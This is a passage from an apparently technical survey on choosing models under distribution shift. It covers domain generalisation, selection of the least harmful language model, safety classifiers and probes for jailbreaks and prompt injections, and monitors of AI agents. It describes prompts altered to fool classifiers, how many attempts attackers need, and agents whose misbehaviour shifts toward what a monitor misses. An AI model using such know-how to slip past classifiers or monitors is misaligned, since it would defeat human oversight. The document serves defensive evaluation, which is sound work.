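Papers often use "leave-one-domain-out" to mean only the outer test. *DSP-Reg* (2026), for example, tests an image-recognition method on a held-out domain but tunes it on validation examples from the training domains. According to *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensors, most studies in that field also choose models this way. The held-out domain can also be a whole dataset of attacks, as in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tests classifiers of malicious prompts.

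### DomainBed

Domain generalisation is the field that tries to train models for domains they have never seen. By 2020 it had produced dozens of specialised training methods, but researchers tuned them in different ways and sometimes didn't say how. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods under equal conditions, using a software package called DomainBed and seven image collections. They trained 45,900 networks. For each method and hidden domain, they tried 20 random settings and chose among them in three ways:

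- Training-domain validation pools validation examples from all the training domains and picks the most accurate model. It assumes that the hidden domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation follows steps 2 and 3 above. It assumes that the training domains and the hidden one are all draws from a larger population of domains.
- Test-domain validation, or the "oracle", picks the model that does best on labelled examples from the hidden domain. A real developer can't do this. To limit the advantage, each method got only 20 queries, one per setting, all at the end of training.

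The average accuracies were:

| Selection method | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Ordinary training, without Colored MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% | 70.7% |

Carefully tuned ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data, was never more than a point behind the best specialised method. It also beat the best results in earlier papers on several of the collections, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, more varied training images and better tuning.

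Some of the earlier advantage of specialised methods may have come from oracle selection, which chooses models using labels from the held-out domain. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colours correlate with the labels, but the correlation changes from domain to domain. With oracle selection, invariant risk minimisation was 70.2% accurate on it, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. With training-domain validation, the figures were 51.8% and 52.0%, so the lead disappeared.

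Leave-one-domain-out selection did worse than training-domain validation, although it looks more like deployment. Most of the difference came from Colored MNIST, where success on one held-out domain is a poor guide to success on the next. Without Colored MNIST, the gap for ordinary training shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Another likely reason is that each model trained during selection sees fewer domains than the final model, so the settings that work best during selection may not be best for the final model.

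### What later studies changed

A recent study tested a more careful use of held-out domains. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, started with 64 training settings and kept the 16 with the best pooled validation accuracy. From these, the rule picked the setting with the highest

score = average accuracy on held-out domains − standard deviation of those accuracies

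The subtraction penalises settings that do well on some domains and badly on others. Zaveri designed this rule on two image collections, then tested it unchanged on 14 domains from two new collections, one of wildlife photographs and one of car interiors. The settings it chose were 0.10 points more accurate overall than those chosen by pooled validation (95% interval −0.69 to 0.96), but they were less accurate on nine of the 14 domains. Differences on individual domains ranged from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.7.

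The rule always picks a setting that scores at least as well in rehearsal as the one pooled validation picks, so better rehearsal scores did not reliably lead to better results on new domains. In an earlier experiment, Zaveri gave equal weight to average and worst-domain accuracy. On product reviews, this rule lowered accuracy by 0.34 points (interval 0.05 to 0.65), and it took three training runs per candidate instead of one. Pooled validation therefore seems a reasonable default for choosing a model. The rehearsal is more useful for measuring how much accuracy that choice could lose.

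Choosing a model on a reserved domain can help a lot if that domain differs from the training data in the same way as deployment does. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, predicted deaths among intensive-care patients in different US regions. They added an artificial feature that matched the true outcome 80–100% of the time in the training regions, 50% in the reserved domain and 10% in the test region. When they chose settings on the training regions, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.31, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Choosing on the reserved domain raised it to 0.68. Without the artificial feature, the reserved domain didn't help. On chest X-rays, for example, the AUC was 0.845 when they chose settings on the reserved domain and 0.862 when they chose them on the training domains.

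A held-out domain may also be less new to a model than the developer thinks. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, tested networks pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. On pictures of everyday objects, accuracy was 67.9% when only the last layer was retrained and 65.5% when the whole network was. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the earlier training, which had included similar photographs. This problem is probably worse for language models, whose training text may include examples from almost any domain.

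Yu and colleagues recommended pretraining without labels and testing each model on several held-out domains at once. With these changes, one of the ten methods they compared rose from seventh place to second, and another fell from third to eighth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, stayed first and beat ordinary training by 2.0 to 3.3 points. DomainBed's finding that nothing clearly beats ordinary training no longer holds, although most specialised methods still gain little.

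*A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) also changed the validation score, adding a penalty for internal features that differ between domains. This improved the selected model for 7, 8 and 9 of 12 training methods on three image collections. However, average accuracy across the 12 methods fell by 0.4 points on the first collection and rose by 0.5 on the second.

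### Choosing the least harmful language model

Most of these experiments involved image classifiers. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measured how much is lost by choosing among language models in advance, using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests from the benchmark HELM Safety. A model's harm is the share of requests for which at least one of two automated judges rated its answer harmful.

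They divided the requests into five parts, picked the model with the least harm on four of them, and measured its harm on the fifth. They compared this with the harm of the hindsight choice, the model with the least harm on the fifth part itself. When they divided the requests at random, the gap in harm was 0.003 to 0.030 (0.3 to 3.0 percentage points), depending on how many models were in the pool. When they kept each category of request together, so that the fifth part contained only new categories, the gap was 0.045 to 0.113.

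A separate run with held-out categories shows how the gap grows with the pool:

| Models in pool | Harm, chosen in advance | Harm, chosen with hindsight | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 23.0% | 18.7% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 19.5% | 12.8% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 16.2% | 6.5% | 9.7 |
| 44 | 11.3% | 0.0% | 11.3 |

A larger pool still halved the harm of the model the developer chose in advance. But the hindsight figure fell faster, so it became a less realistic target.

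In pools of two models, the advance choice was worse 6% of the time with random parts, by 4 points on average. With held-out categories, it was worse 21% of the time, by 20 points.

### Optimism from hindsight

The gap in these experiments is larger than the true selection regret, because the hindsight model's low score is partly luck. Suppose all 44 models would give harmful answers to 10% of requests in the long run, and each is tested on 80 requests. If their failures are independent, the lowest observed rate will average about 3.4%. A model chosen in advance will average 10%, so the gap will average about 6.6 points even though the true regret is zero.

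Bhatti and Vaddina separate the two parts:

expected gap = regret of the advance choice + optimism of the hindsight choice

For k models, n independent test requests and m independent requests used for choosing, they prove that

optimism ≤ √(log k / 2n)

regret ≤ √(log k / 2m) + 2Δ

where Δ is the largest difference between any model's expected harm on the two kinds of request. More data shrinks both square roots but not the 2Δ, so a developer can't remove the cost of a shift by testing on more of the old categories.

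With 44 models and about 79 test requests, the limit on optimism is 15.5 points, which exceeds the measured gap of 11.3, so the formula alone doesn't show how much of the gap is regret. But the random division involves no systematic shift, and its gap was only 3.0 points, which suggests that the new categories caused most of the 11.3. Bhatti and Vaddina caution against subtracting one gap from the other, because the two divisions also differ in other ways.

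The size of the effect varies widely. On six other sets of safety tests, the gap between two models with categories held out was at most 0.8 points. On HELM Safety, the full-pool gap fell from 11.3 points to 1.2 when only one of the judges, a GPT model, decided what was harmful. Removing copyright requests reduced the difference between held-out and random parts for two models from 4.1 points to 1.1. The results are good evidence that new categories can make advance choices worse, but a loss of 11 points is not typical.

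Choosing only for low harm can also favor a model that refuses too often. The least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. Those refusals should count as errors, like other false alarms, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would win. The choice of judge also matters, because the two judges disagreed about which model was safest.

### Too few domains, or the wrong ones

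Zaveri tested on 14 domains and still got an interval 1.6 points wide. Halving that width would take roughly 56 domains, if the new ones varied as much as the old. Adding examples within each domain or repeating the training with new random seeds would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between domains. With only three or four domains, a developer can tell if a rule is disastrous, but not if it is slightly better than another.

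All the held-out domains may also differ from deployment. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* used source data to tune methods for setting prediction intervals. Improvements on the source data predicted improvements in deployment when the two sets of conditions overlapped. When deployment involved conditions outside the source data, such as concrete older than any tested specimen, the rank correlation between the improvements was only 0.04. *REVELIO* (2025) trained a model to estimate people's mental workload from sensor data, using every available domain except driving. The model's AUC on driving was 0.41, below chance, so training on a variety of domains did not guarantee success on a new one.

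The developer should therefore hide domains that are likely to differ from the rest in the way deployment will. They can hide one country at a time if the product will launch in a new country, or hide customers if it will serve new ones. Hiding long documents would reveal little about how well the classifiers will work on spreadsheets.

Repeated rehearsals on the same domains make results look too good, as choosing a model with hindsight does. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good selection rules on the same few domains, and each rule's average regret has an independent standard error of 1 point. The best-looking rule will appear about 1.5 points better than it is. Yu and colleagues point out that knowing the test domains can also influence the range of settings researchers try, even if they use only training domains to make the final choice.

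Testing on several hidden domains at once reduces this advantage, because a setting is less likely to suit all of them by luck. In one group of backgrounds from the image collection NICO++, choosing with hindsight raised accuracy by 1.26 points with one hidden domain and 0.72 with three. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest limiting the number of queries or adding random noise to each reported accuracy. A developer can also write down the selection rule before seeing any results and keep one domain untouched until the final choice. If they then change the choice because of that last test, they have used the domain for selection and need a new one to estimate the risk.

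## Choosing safety classifiers

A safety classifier labels a language model's inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless, so that a system can block or review the harmful ones. The methods from earlier sections apply here, but harmful inputs usually make up a tiny share of traffic, and the people who send them want to get past whichever classifier is in use.

### When attacks are rare

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it doesn't flag. Suppose classifier X has a miss rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%, while Y has a miss rate of 15% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table compares them on a balanced test, where half the inputs are attacks, and in traffic with 100 attacks per million inputs:

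| | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the balanced test | 97.0% | 92.5% |
| Attacks caught per million inputs | 95 | 85 |
| False alarms per million inputs | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Share of flagged inputs that are attacks | 0.9% | 7.8% |

X scores much higher than Y on the balanced test. In traffic, it catches 10 more attacks than Y but raises about 9,000 more false alarms, or about 900 for each extra attack caught. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a quick second check, but not if it blocks a customer.

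If a miss costs c times as much as a false alarm and attacks make up a share π of inputs, X has the lower expected cost when

c × π × (0.15 − 0.05) > (1 − π) × (0.01 − 0.001)

At 100 attacks per million inputs, X is better only if c exceeds about 900. The threshold is about 1,800 at 50 per million and 450 at 200 per million, so the developer needs at least a rough idea of how common attacks are. If all errors were equally bad, X would be better only when attacks made up more than 8.3% of inputs. Accuracy on traffic doesn't help with the choice, because at 100 attacks per million a classifier that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, compared with 99.9% for Y and 99.0% for X.

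Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold score for flagging an input. Raising classifier X's threshold might lower its false positive rate to 0.1% while it still misses fewer attacks than classifier Y. It is therefore best to compare candidates at a single false positive rate that the developer can accept.

The problem is just as hard with real classifiers. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three openly available classifiers on 13 public datasets. On average across the datasets, Qwen3Guard missed 46% of harmful cases and flagged 7% of harmless ones, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard missed 49% and flagged 6%. If those rates held in traffic with 100 attacks per million inputs, Qwen3Guard would catch three more attacks per million inputs and raise about 10,000 more false alarms.

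### Why random labels reveal little about misses

Suppose the developer labels 10,000 inputs picked at random from traffic. X will flag about 100 harmless ones and Y about 10, enough to show that Y has the lower false positive rate. But the sample will contain only one attack on average, and 37% of such samples will contain none. X misses five attacks per million inputs, so the developer would have to label about 200,000 inputs to find one miss. Even a million labeled inputs, including 100 attacks, would leave a margin of error of roughly 6 to 9 points on the 10-point gap between the miss rates, depending on how many attacks both classifiers miss.

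To compare the two classifiers, the developer can again label only the inputs that exactly one of them flags. If X flags everything that Y flags, there are about 9,000 such inputs per million, and 10 of them are attacks. Labelling these shows the same difference between the classifiers as labelling the whole million. It doesn't show how many attacks both classifiers miss, which the developer needs to know to decide whether either is good enough.

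Developers usually measure misses on collections of known attacks and false positives on ordinary traffic, then combine the two using a guess at how common attacks are. This assumes label shift, which means that attacks can be more or less common in deployment but must resemble those in the collection.

### Holding out whole datasets

Max Fomin tested that assumption in *When Benchmarks Lie* using probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a set of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. These included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model processes for someone else).

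The main measure was AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For probes that read Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 when Fomin held out each whole dataset in turn. The results for four underlying models were:

| Model that the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets held out |
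| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The Llama probe ranks last in cross-validation, but it beats the two Qwen probes by about 7 and 8 points when whole datasets are held out. The gap between probes can be much larger on individual attacks than on average. On one dataset of injections aimed at tool-using agents, the Llama probe detected 98.9% and the smaller Qwen probe detected none.

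One reason for the drop is that six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset. A classifier identified a prompt's dataset correctly 96.6% of the time from sparse-autoencoder features, which break activations down into many rarely active components, and 89.1% of the time from the raw activations used for the 0.912 result. Single-class datasets don't explain the whole drop, because accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on five datasets with a real mixture of both classes when the dataset was held out.

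Fomin tried seven remedies, and none closed the gap. The best raised accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.7 points. Three others reweighted the training data by dataset size or attack category, which lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Another removed the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of injections and lowered it by 34.4 points on another, probably because some of those directions also help to identify attacks.

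### What separability does to importance weights

Fomin didn't test importance weights, but datasets this easy to tell apart tend to make them unreliable. Suppose the developer trains the weighting classifier on equal numbers of validation and deployment prompts, and it separates them almost perfectly. A validation prompt with a 1% probability of coming from deployment gets a weight of about 0.01, while one with a 90% probability gets a weight of 9 and counts as much as about 900 of the 1% prompts. The estimated miss rate then depends mostly on the few validation prompts that the weighting classifier misclassified.

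Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found a less visible version of this failure. The study used weights limited to between 0.1 and 10 to keep prediction sets reliable after a shift. For three of the four safety classifiers, the classifier used to compute the weights separated old and new inputs perfectly, and every weight fell to 0.1, which is equivalent to using no weights. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which normally looks ideal but here meant that the reweighting had stopped working.

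Leong recovered useful weights by compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights. In a test with real jailbreaks, the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets that contained the right answer rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, against a target of 90%. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again.

Perfect separation can also result from overfitting. In a control experiment, Leong split one set of harmless prompts at random, so there was no shift. The weighting classifier was still 94% accurate on the prompts it had trained on, but close to chance on new ones. A developer should therefore check the classifier on new inputs before concluding that deployment is very different. Fomin's 96.6% comes from cross-validation, so those datasets are easy to distinguish.

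### The mix of attacks

Even with reliable miss rates for each kind of attack, the choice depends on how common each kind is. Fomin compared the Llama probe, using a high threshold and with whole datasets held out, with two classifiers from Meta:

| | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful requests detected | 36.7% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks detected | 48.5% | 28.9% | 59.5% |
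| Indirect prompt injections detected | 37.3% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

If every attack were either a plain request or a jailbreak, LlamaGuard would catch more attacks than the probe when over 48% were plain requests. Its false positive rate is also slightly lower than the probe's. But that rate is still 3%, or 30,000 false alarms per million harmless inputs, compared with 4,000 for PromptGuard 2. When attacks are very rare, that difference could easily outweigh the extra attacks PromptGuard 2 misses.

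A language model can also act as the classifier, in which case the developer is choosing a prompt as well as a model. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B with four prompts for the same job. Depending on the prompt, it detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, with false positive rates from 0.5% to 18.9%. A developer who tests only one prompt could easily reject a good model.

### A larger test of the same kind

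*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the held-out test with 29 datasets and five probe architectures. It comes from the same company and reuses many of the same datasets, so it is not fully independent. In cross-validation, the simplest probe had an AUC of 0.998. With whole datasets held out, overall accuracy was between 77.5% and 82.1%, depending on the architecture. Accuracy varied across held-out datasets with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points, so the dataset mattered far more than the architecture.

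The ranking of architectures also changed with the dataset and the metric. On one set of injections, the simplest probe detected every attack and a more complex one, MultiMax, detected 6.6%, yet MultiMax had the highest overall accuracy. An attention probe had the highest AUC when David and colleagues averaged over datasets, but a third architecture did when they pooled the predictions.

Ranking the architectures by accuracy on their worst dataset would not clearly favor any of them. On one dataset of harmless conversations with tool-using assistants, every architecture was right less than 3% of the time. MultiMax would rank first, 2.9% to 2.8%, a difference of two or three prompts out of 2,500.

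The fall is steeper at a fixed false positive rate. With thresholds that allowed 1% false positives, the simplest probe detected 97.4% of attacks in cross-validation, but an average of only 38.9% on the seven held-out datasets that contained both classes. This was even though David and colleagues reset the threshold for each dataset. A developer like the one in the earlier example, who believes a classifier catches 95 attacks in 100 with a 1% false positive rate, might have one that catches about 40.

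### How Google DeepMind chose a probe for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) took distribution shift into account from the start when choosing a classifier to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash reuses activations that the model already computes, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge each prompt.

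They made the test data different from the validation data on purpose. Validation used short attacks and short harmless prompts that had nothing to do with coding. The harmless short prompts in the test were all about coding. The test also included multi-turn conversations, legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, disguised attacks, and prompts filled with code that were often more than 900,000 tokens long. This gave nine error rates for each candidate, which they combined into one score:

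score = [50 × (false positive rate on ordinary prompts) + 2 × (false positive rate on security questions) + 5 × (miss rate)] / 57

Each rate in the formula is an average over the test sets of that kind. The weights work like a deployment prior. If all errors were equally bad, the score would be the error rate in a deployment with 87.7% ordinary prompts, 3.5% security questions and 8.8% attacks. Real attacks are much rarer, so the weights must also reflect how bad each kind of error is. With 100 attacks per million inputs, weights of 5 and 50 imply that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm on an ordinary prompt. With only those two weights, X would score slightly better than Y, at 1.36% compared with 1.45%.

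Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, which would have put Y clearly in first place. They raised it to 5 because the original weights led to extremely high miss rates. For example, a standard attention probe tied for third place under the old weights while missing 92% of attacks in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues published the results under both sets of weights. A developer who changes the weights after seeing the scores should also publish both, since the change can decide which model ranks first.

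They trained each architecture with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation score. Compared with the median seed, this improved the test score by an average of 0.008 (0.8 percentage points) and a median of 0.003. For one architecture, the chosen seed was worse than the median seed. Choosing the seed with the best test score for each architecture would have improved the score by about 0.021 on average, so validation captured just over a third of the possible gain. Some of the remaining gain was probably due to luck that no validation set could have predicted.

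Architecture mattered more. With median seeds, the reported test score was 0.064 for a simple linear probe and 0.025 for the best design (lower is better), and some designs did worse than the linear probe. Long prompts explain much of the difference. An attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens in a prompt, so a short harmful request in a huge amount of code can have too little effect on the result. Newer designs instead use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of tokens. But a long prompt then offers more chances for a false alarm, and one design that used the maximum flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

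Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 probe designs. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve a score. The best design improved less on the test data than on the validation data. They attribute part of the early progress to lucky random seeds, a common problem when a search compares many candidates on the same data.

### Three rules applied to the same table

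A standard attention probe missed 87.9% of attacks in long prompts but scored only 3.5% overall. Each of the five attack sets counts for 1/57 of the score, so this failure added about 1.5 points. Without it, the probe would have scored about 2.0%, as good as any in the table. A developer who looked only at the overall score could miss a weakness that attackers would find very useful.

Other ways of summarising the nine error rates lead to different choices. The table shows six of the 16 candidates. "Rolling" probes score short stretches of text, and the two versions here differ in how they combine the scores at test time:

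| Classifier | Published score | Plain average of nine rates | Worst rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 2.0% | 10.3% | 20.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 2.4% | 10.3% | 35.5% |
| Rolling probe, single highest tokens | 2.5% | 9.4% | 23.0% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 2.5% | 11.0% | 32.1% |
| Rolling probe, highest stretch | 2.6% | 11.4% | 42.5% |
| Standard attention probe | 3.5% | 21.5% | 87.9% |

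Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks first under both the published score and the worst-rate rule, while the rolling probe that uses the single highest tokens ranks first under the plain average. The two are close under the worst-rate rule because both do worst on the same set of 431 disguised attacks, where Flash missed about 10 fewer than the probe. That difference could be due to chance.

Minimax regret is a third criterion, and in this real data its choice changes when irrelevant candidates are removed. Among all 16 candidates, Flash has the smallest worst-case regret, at 18.0 points, compared with 19.3 for the rolling probe. Three candidates flag more than a tenth of long harmless prompts, so nobody would release them. Without those three, the rolling probe has the smallest worst-case regret, at 9.8 points, while Flash's is still 18.0. Flash's regret comes from harmless multi-turn conversations about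 security. The error rates on that set are all multiples of about 1.64%, which suggests that it has only 61 conversations.

For their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues picked the rolling probe that uses the highest stretch instead of either of these, because its results varied less from seed to seed. In simulated repeats of the whole selection process, it beat the other rolling probe 48% of the time, so the published scores gave no reason to prefer either. However, it missed 42.5% of the disguised attacks, while the other version missed 23.0%. A developer most worried about such attacks might have accepted the extra variation. All these comparisons use the test set to choose, so the winners' error rates are probably a little lower than they would be on new data.

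A developer may be able to combine a probe with a language model judge, which takes more compute, instead of choosing between them. A cascade uses the probe's classification when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends the remaining prompts to the language model. With the chosen probe, sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. The cascade is another candidate to compare with the individual classifiers. The best probe for it may not be the best probe on its own, because the probe's confident errors matter more in a cascade than its overall error rate.

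### When the attacker has unlimited attempts

Minimax risk is attractive when a system faces attackers, but it only helps in choosing a classifier if the uncertainty set is limited. If the set includes every input that someone could write with unlimited time, it almost certainly contains an attack that X misses and another that Y misses. The worst-case miss rate is then 100% for both, as it is for any other imperfect classifier, so minimax risk can't rank them.

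The number of attempts shows how the difference disappears. If each attempt independently has the same chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − miss rate)ᵏ:

| Attempts | X (5% miss rate) | Y (15% miss rate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 14% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures will do better than these figures. But the table still shows why limiting attempts makes the comparison meaningful again. If the system suspends an account after three flagged inputs, an attacker with one account has a 14% chance of getting past X and a 39% chance of getting past Y.

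The same limit would make X's false alarms far more damaging. Someone who sent 1,000 harmless inputs would trigger X about 10 times and almost certainly lose the account. With Y, the chance of three or more false alarms is about 8%. X could be practical only with a more forgiving rule, such as a limit on flags per day, but that would also give attackers more attempts. The developer is therefore choosing a classifier and a response to its flags together.

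In a fair comparison, attackers target each candidate separately, with the same knowledge and the same number of attempts for each. Old attacks can be misleading because they were designed to fool a particular classifier. Leong used 22 harmful prompts that had been altered to fool a version of the classifier DeBERTa, which scored them close to zero. Llama Guard scored 18 of the 22 above 0.5. It looks far better on these prompts, but they had not been altered to fool Llama Guard.

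The candidate classifiers may perform about equally well against stronger attackers. Kramár and colleagues say that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe. Their rankings are therefore most useful for ordinary misuse and for attackers who give up quickly.

### Detecting a shift after release

A developer who chose a classifier for one mix of inputs will want to know when the mix changes. The simplest monitor needs no labels and watches the classifier's own scores. Leong tested one that works as follows:

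1. Save the first 100 scores as a reference.
2. Keep a moving window of the latest 100 scores.
3. For every possible score, compare the share of the reference below it with the share of the window below it, and take the largest difference. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
4. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold, set so that about 97% of 50 trial streams without a shift stay below it.

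The monitor detected the shift without a false alarm in 86.8% of 800 runs, which covered four classifiers and five kinds of shift and included runs with a 200-score window. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 inputs on average. Speed depended on the combination of classifier and shift. The monitor took 28 inputs to detect reworded harmful prompts with DeBERTa and 70 with Llama Guard, but it detected prompts altered to fool DeBERTa faster with Llama Guard. If two candidates are otherwise equal, the developer could reasonably prefer the one that is easier to monitor.

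These conditions were easy because all the traffic changed at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, the monitor detected the shift reliably only when at least 20% of the traffic changed. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a shift in 4% of the traffic after about 930 inputs. That was the smallest share Leong tested, but it is still 400 times the attack rate in the example of X and Y, which is 100 per million. Even if attacks there became ten times as common, their rate would still be far below 4%.

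The monitor also reacts to harmless changes. When Leong used harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on representative traffic should lower that rate. Even then, an alarm doesn't show that the classifier has become less accurate.

A successful attack gets a harmless-looking score, which is a more basic weakness. When Leong fed the 22 altered prompts to DeBERTa, the monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. A second classifier can help, since an attack on one may not fool the other. In another set of 49 prompts that had fooled DeBERTa, Llama Guard flagged 37 and the best alternative flagged 46. This is a good reason to keep running the runner-up on at least some traffic after the choice. The protection is limited, however. In a test where the attacker had full access to both classifiers,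 both scored 11 of 20 prompts below 0.5.

Someone still has to check which flags are right, but privacy rules may forbid anyone to read the inputs. Faulkner and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 predict whether a safety classifier's decision was correct. They gave it 10 labelled examples from public datasets and tested it on a different dataset. The three classifiers were right 58–69% of the time, and the best version of the method correctly judged 79–84% of their decisions. If you know whether a yes-or-no decision is right, you also know the correct answer, so GPT-5.4 was in effect a second, more accurate classifier.

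Results varied a lot between datasets. For Qwen3Guard, only 6 to 8 of the 13 datasets showed an improvement over assuming that every decision is correct. When even a language model could not read the text and had to be replaced by a small network that used scrambled numerical representations of it, the gain was at most 3 points, and for Qwen3Guard there was none. The rarity of attacks is a problem here as well. If a million inputs included only 100 attacks and the second classifier wrongly called 1% of the harmless inputs harmful, it would report about 10,000 misses that weren't real.

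## Choosing oversight models whose inputs react to them

An oversight model evaluates another model's behaviour. Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers during training, and monitors to detect misbehaviour in an AI agent's work. Both can change the inputs they later receive. A language model learns to produce more of whatever its reward model scores highly, and an agent may try another route after a monitor blocks it. The methods in earlier sections assume that all candidates would face the same deployment distribution, even if the developer doesn't know what it is, but each candidate oversight model may face a different one.

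### Stable and optimal choices

Perdomo and colleagues named this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let D(h) be the distribution of inputs and correct answers that results from deploying model h. Then R(h′; D(h)) is the risk of model h′ on the inputs that result from deploying h.

- Model h is performatively stable if R(h; D(h)) ≤ R(h′; D(h)) for every candidate h′. No other candidate does better on the inputs that h produces.
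- Model h is performatively optimal if R(h; D(h)) ≤ R(h′; D(h′)) for every candidate h′. It has the lowest risk when each candidate faces the inputs that it produces itself.

Suppose customers learn which documents the classifier in use gets wrong, and start handling more of those by hand. The mixes and error rates might then be:

| Classifier in use | Resulting mix (short / long / non-English) | A | B | C |
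| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 85 / 5 / 10 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 11.9% |
| B | 40 / 40 / 20 | 11.6% | 9.2% | 11.8% |
| C | 0 / 100 / 0 | 20.0% | 13.0% | 12.0% |

Each classifier is the best one for its own mix, so all three are stable. A developer who releases B and later compares the candidates on fresh labels will find B ahead and keep it, with an error rate of 9.2%. But A's error rate would have been 5.4% once customers had adjusted, so A is optimal. B's selection regret is zero on its own mix and 3.8 points if each candidate is judged on the mix it produces. A's error rate leaves out the work of customers, though, who would handle most of the long documents themselves. A developer should count that work in the loss.

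Sometimes no candidate is stable. Suppose a developer is choosing between a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and one that reads only its actions. Once either is in use, the remaining misbehaviour shifts towards whatever that monitor handles badly:

| Monitor in use | Reasoning monitor misses | Action monitor misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning monitor | 40% | 25% |
| Action monitor | 15% | 50% |

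When the reasoning monitor is in use, the action monitor looks better, so the developer switches. The misbehaviour then changes, the reasoning monitor looks better, and the developer switches back. A developer who follows the latest data will keep switching indefinitely. The reasoning monitor is the better choice because it misses 40% of the misbehaviour that occurs while it is in use, whereas the action monitor misses 50% while it is in use. The developer can learn this only by comparing each monitor's record from when it was in use.

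### How a reward model shifts its own inputs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains a language model to get high scores from it. A penalty, β, keeps the language model close to the version it started from, called the reference model. If this training fully succeeds, the result is a distribution that Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) take as their starting point in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*:

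new frequency of output x ∝ exp(r(x)/β) × reference frequency of x

Here r(x) is the reward model's score, so each candidate reward model leads to a different distribution. The exponential factor acts as an importance weight, so in principle the developer could have people grade one sample of reference outputs, then reweight those grades for each candidate.

Suppose the scores of reference outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights have to average 1, which makes them w = exp(r/β − 1/(2β²)). The average squared weight is exp(1/β²), so

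effective sample size / actual sample size = exp(−1/β²)

A lower β allows stronger training and leaves less information in the old sample:

| β | Average score after training | Effective share | Effective size of 10,000 old outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 78% | 7,788 |
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 3,679 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8% | 183 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.00001% | less than 1 |

At a β of 0.25, the average output after training has a score that only about 1 in 30,000 reference outputs reaches, so a sample of 10,000 probably contains no output that good. Only the ratio of the scores to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A developer should therefore put all the candidates' scores on the same scale before comparing them at the same β.

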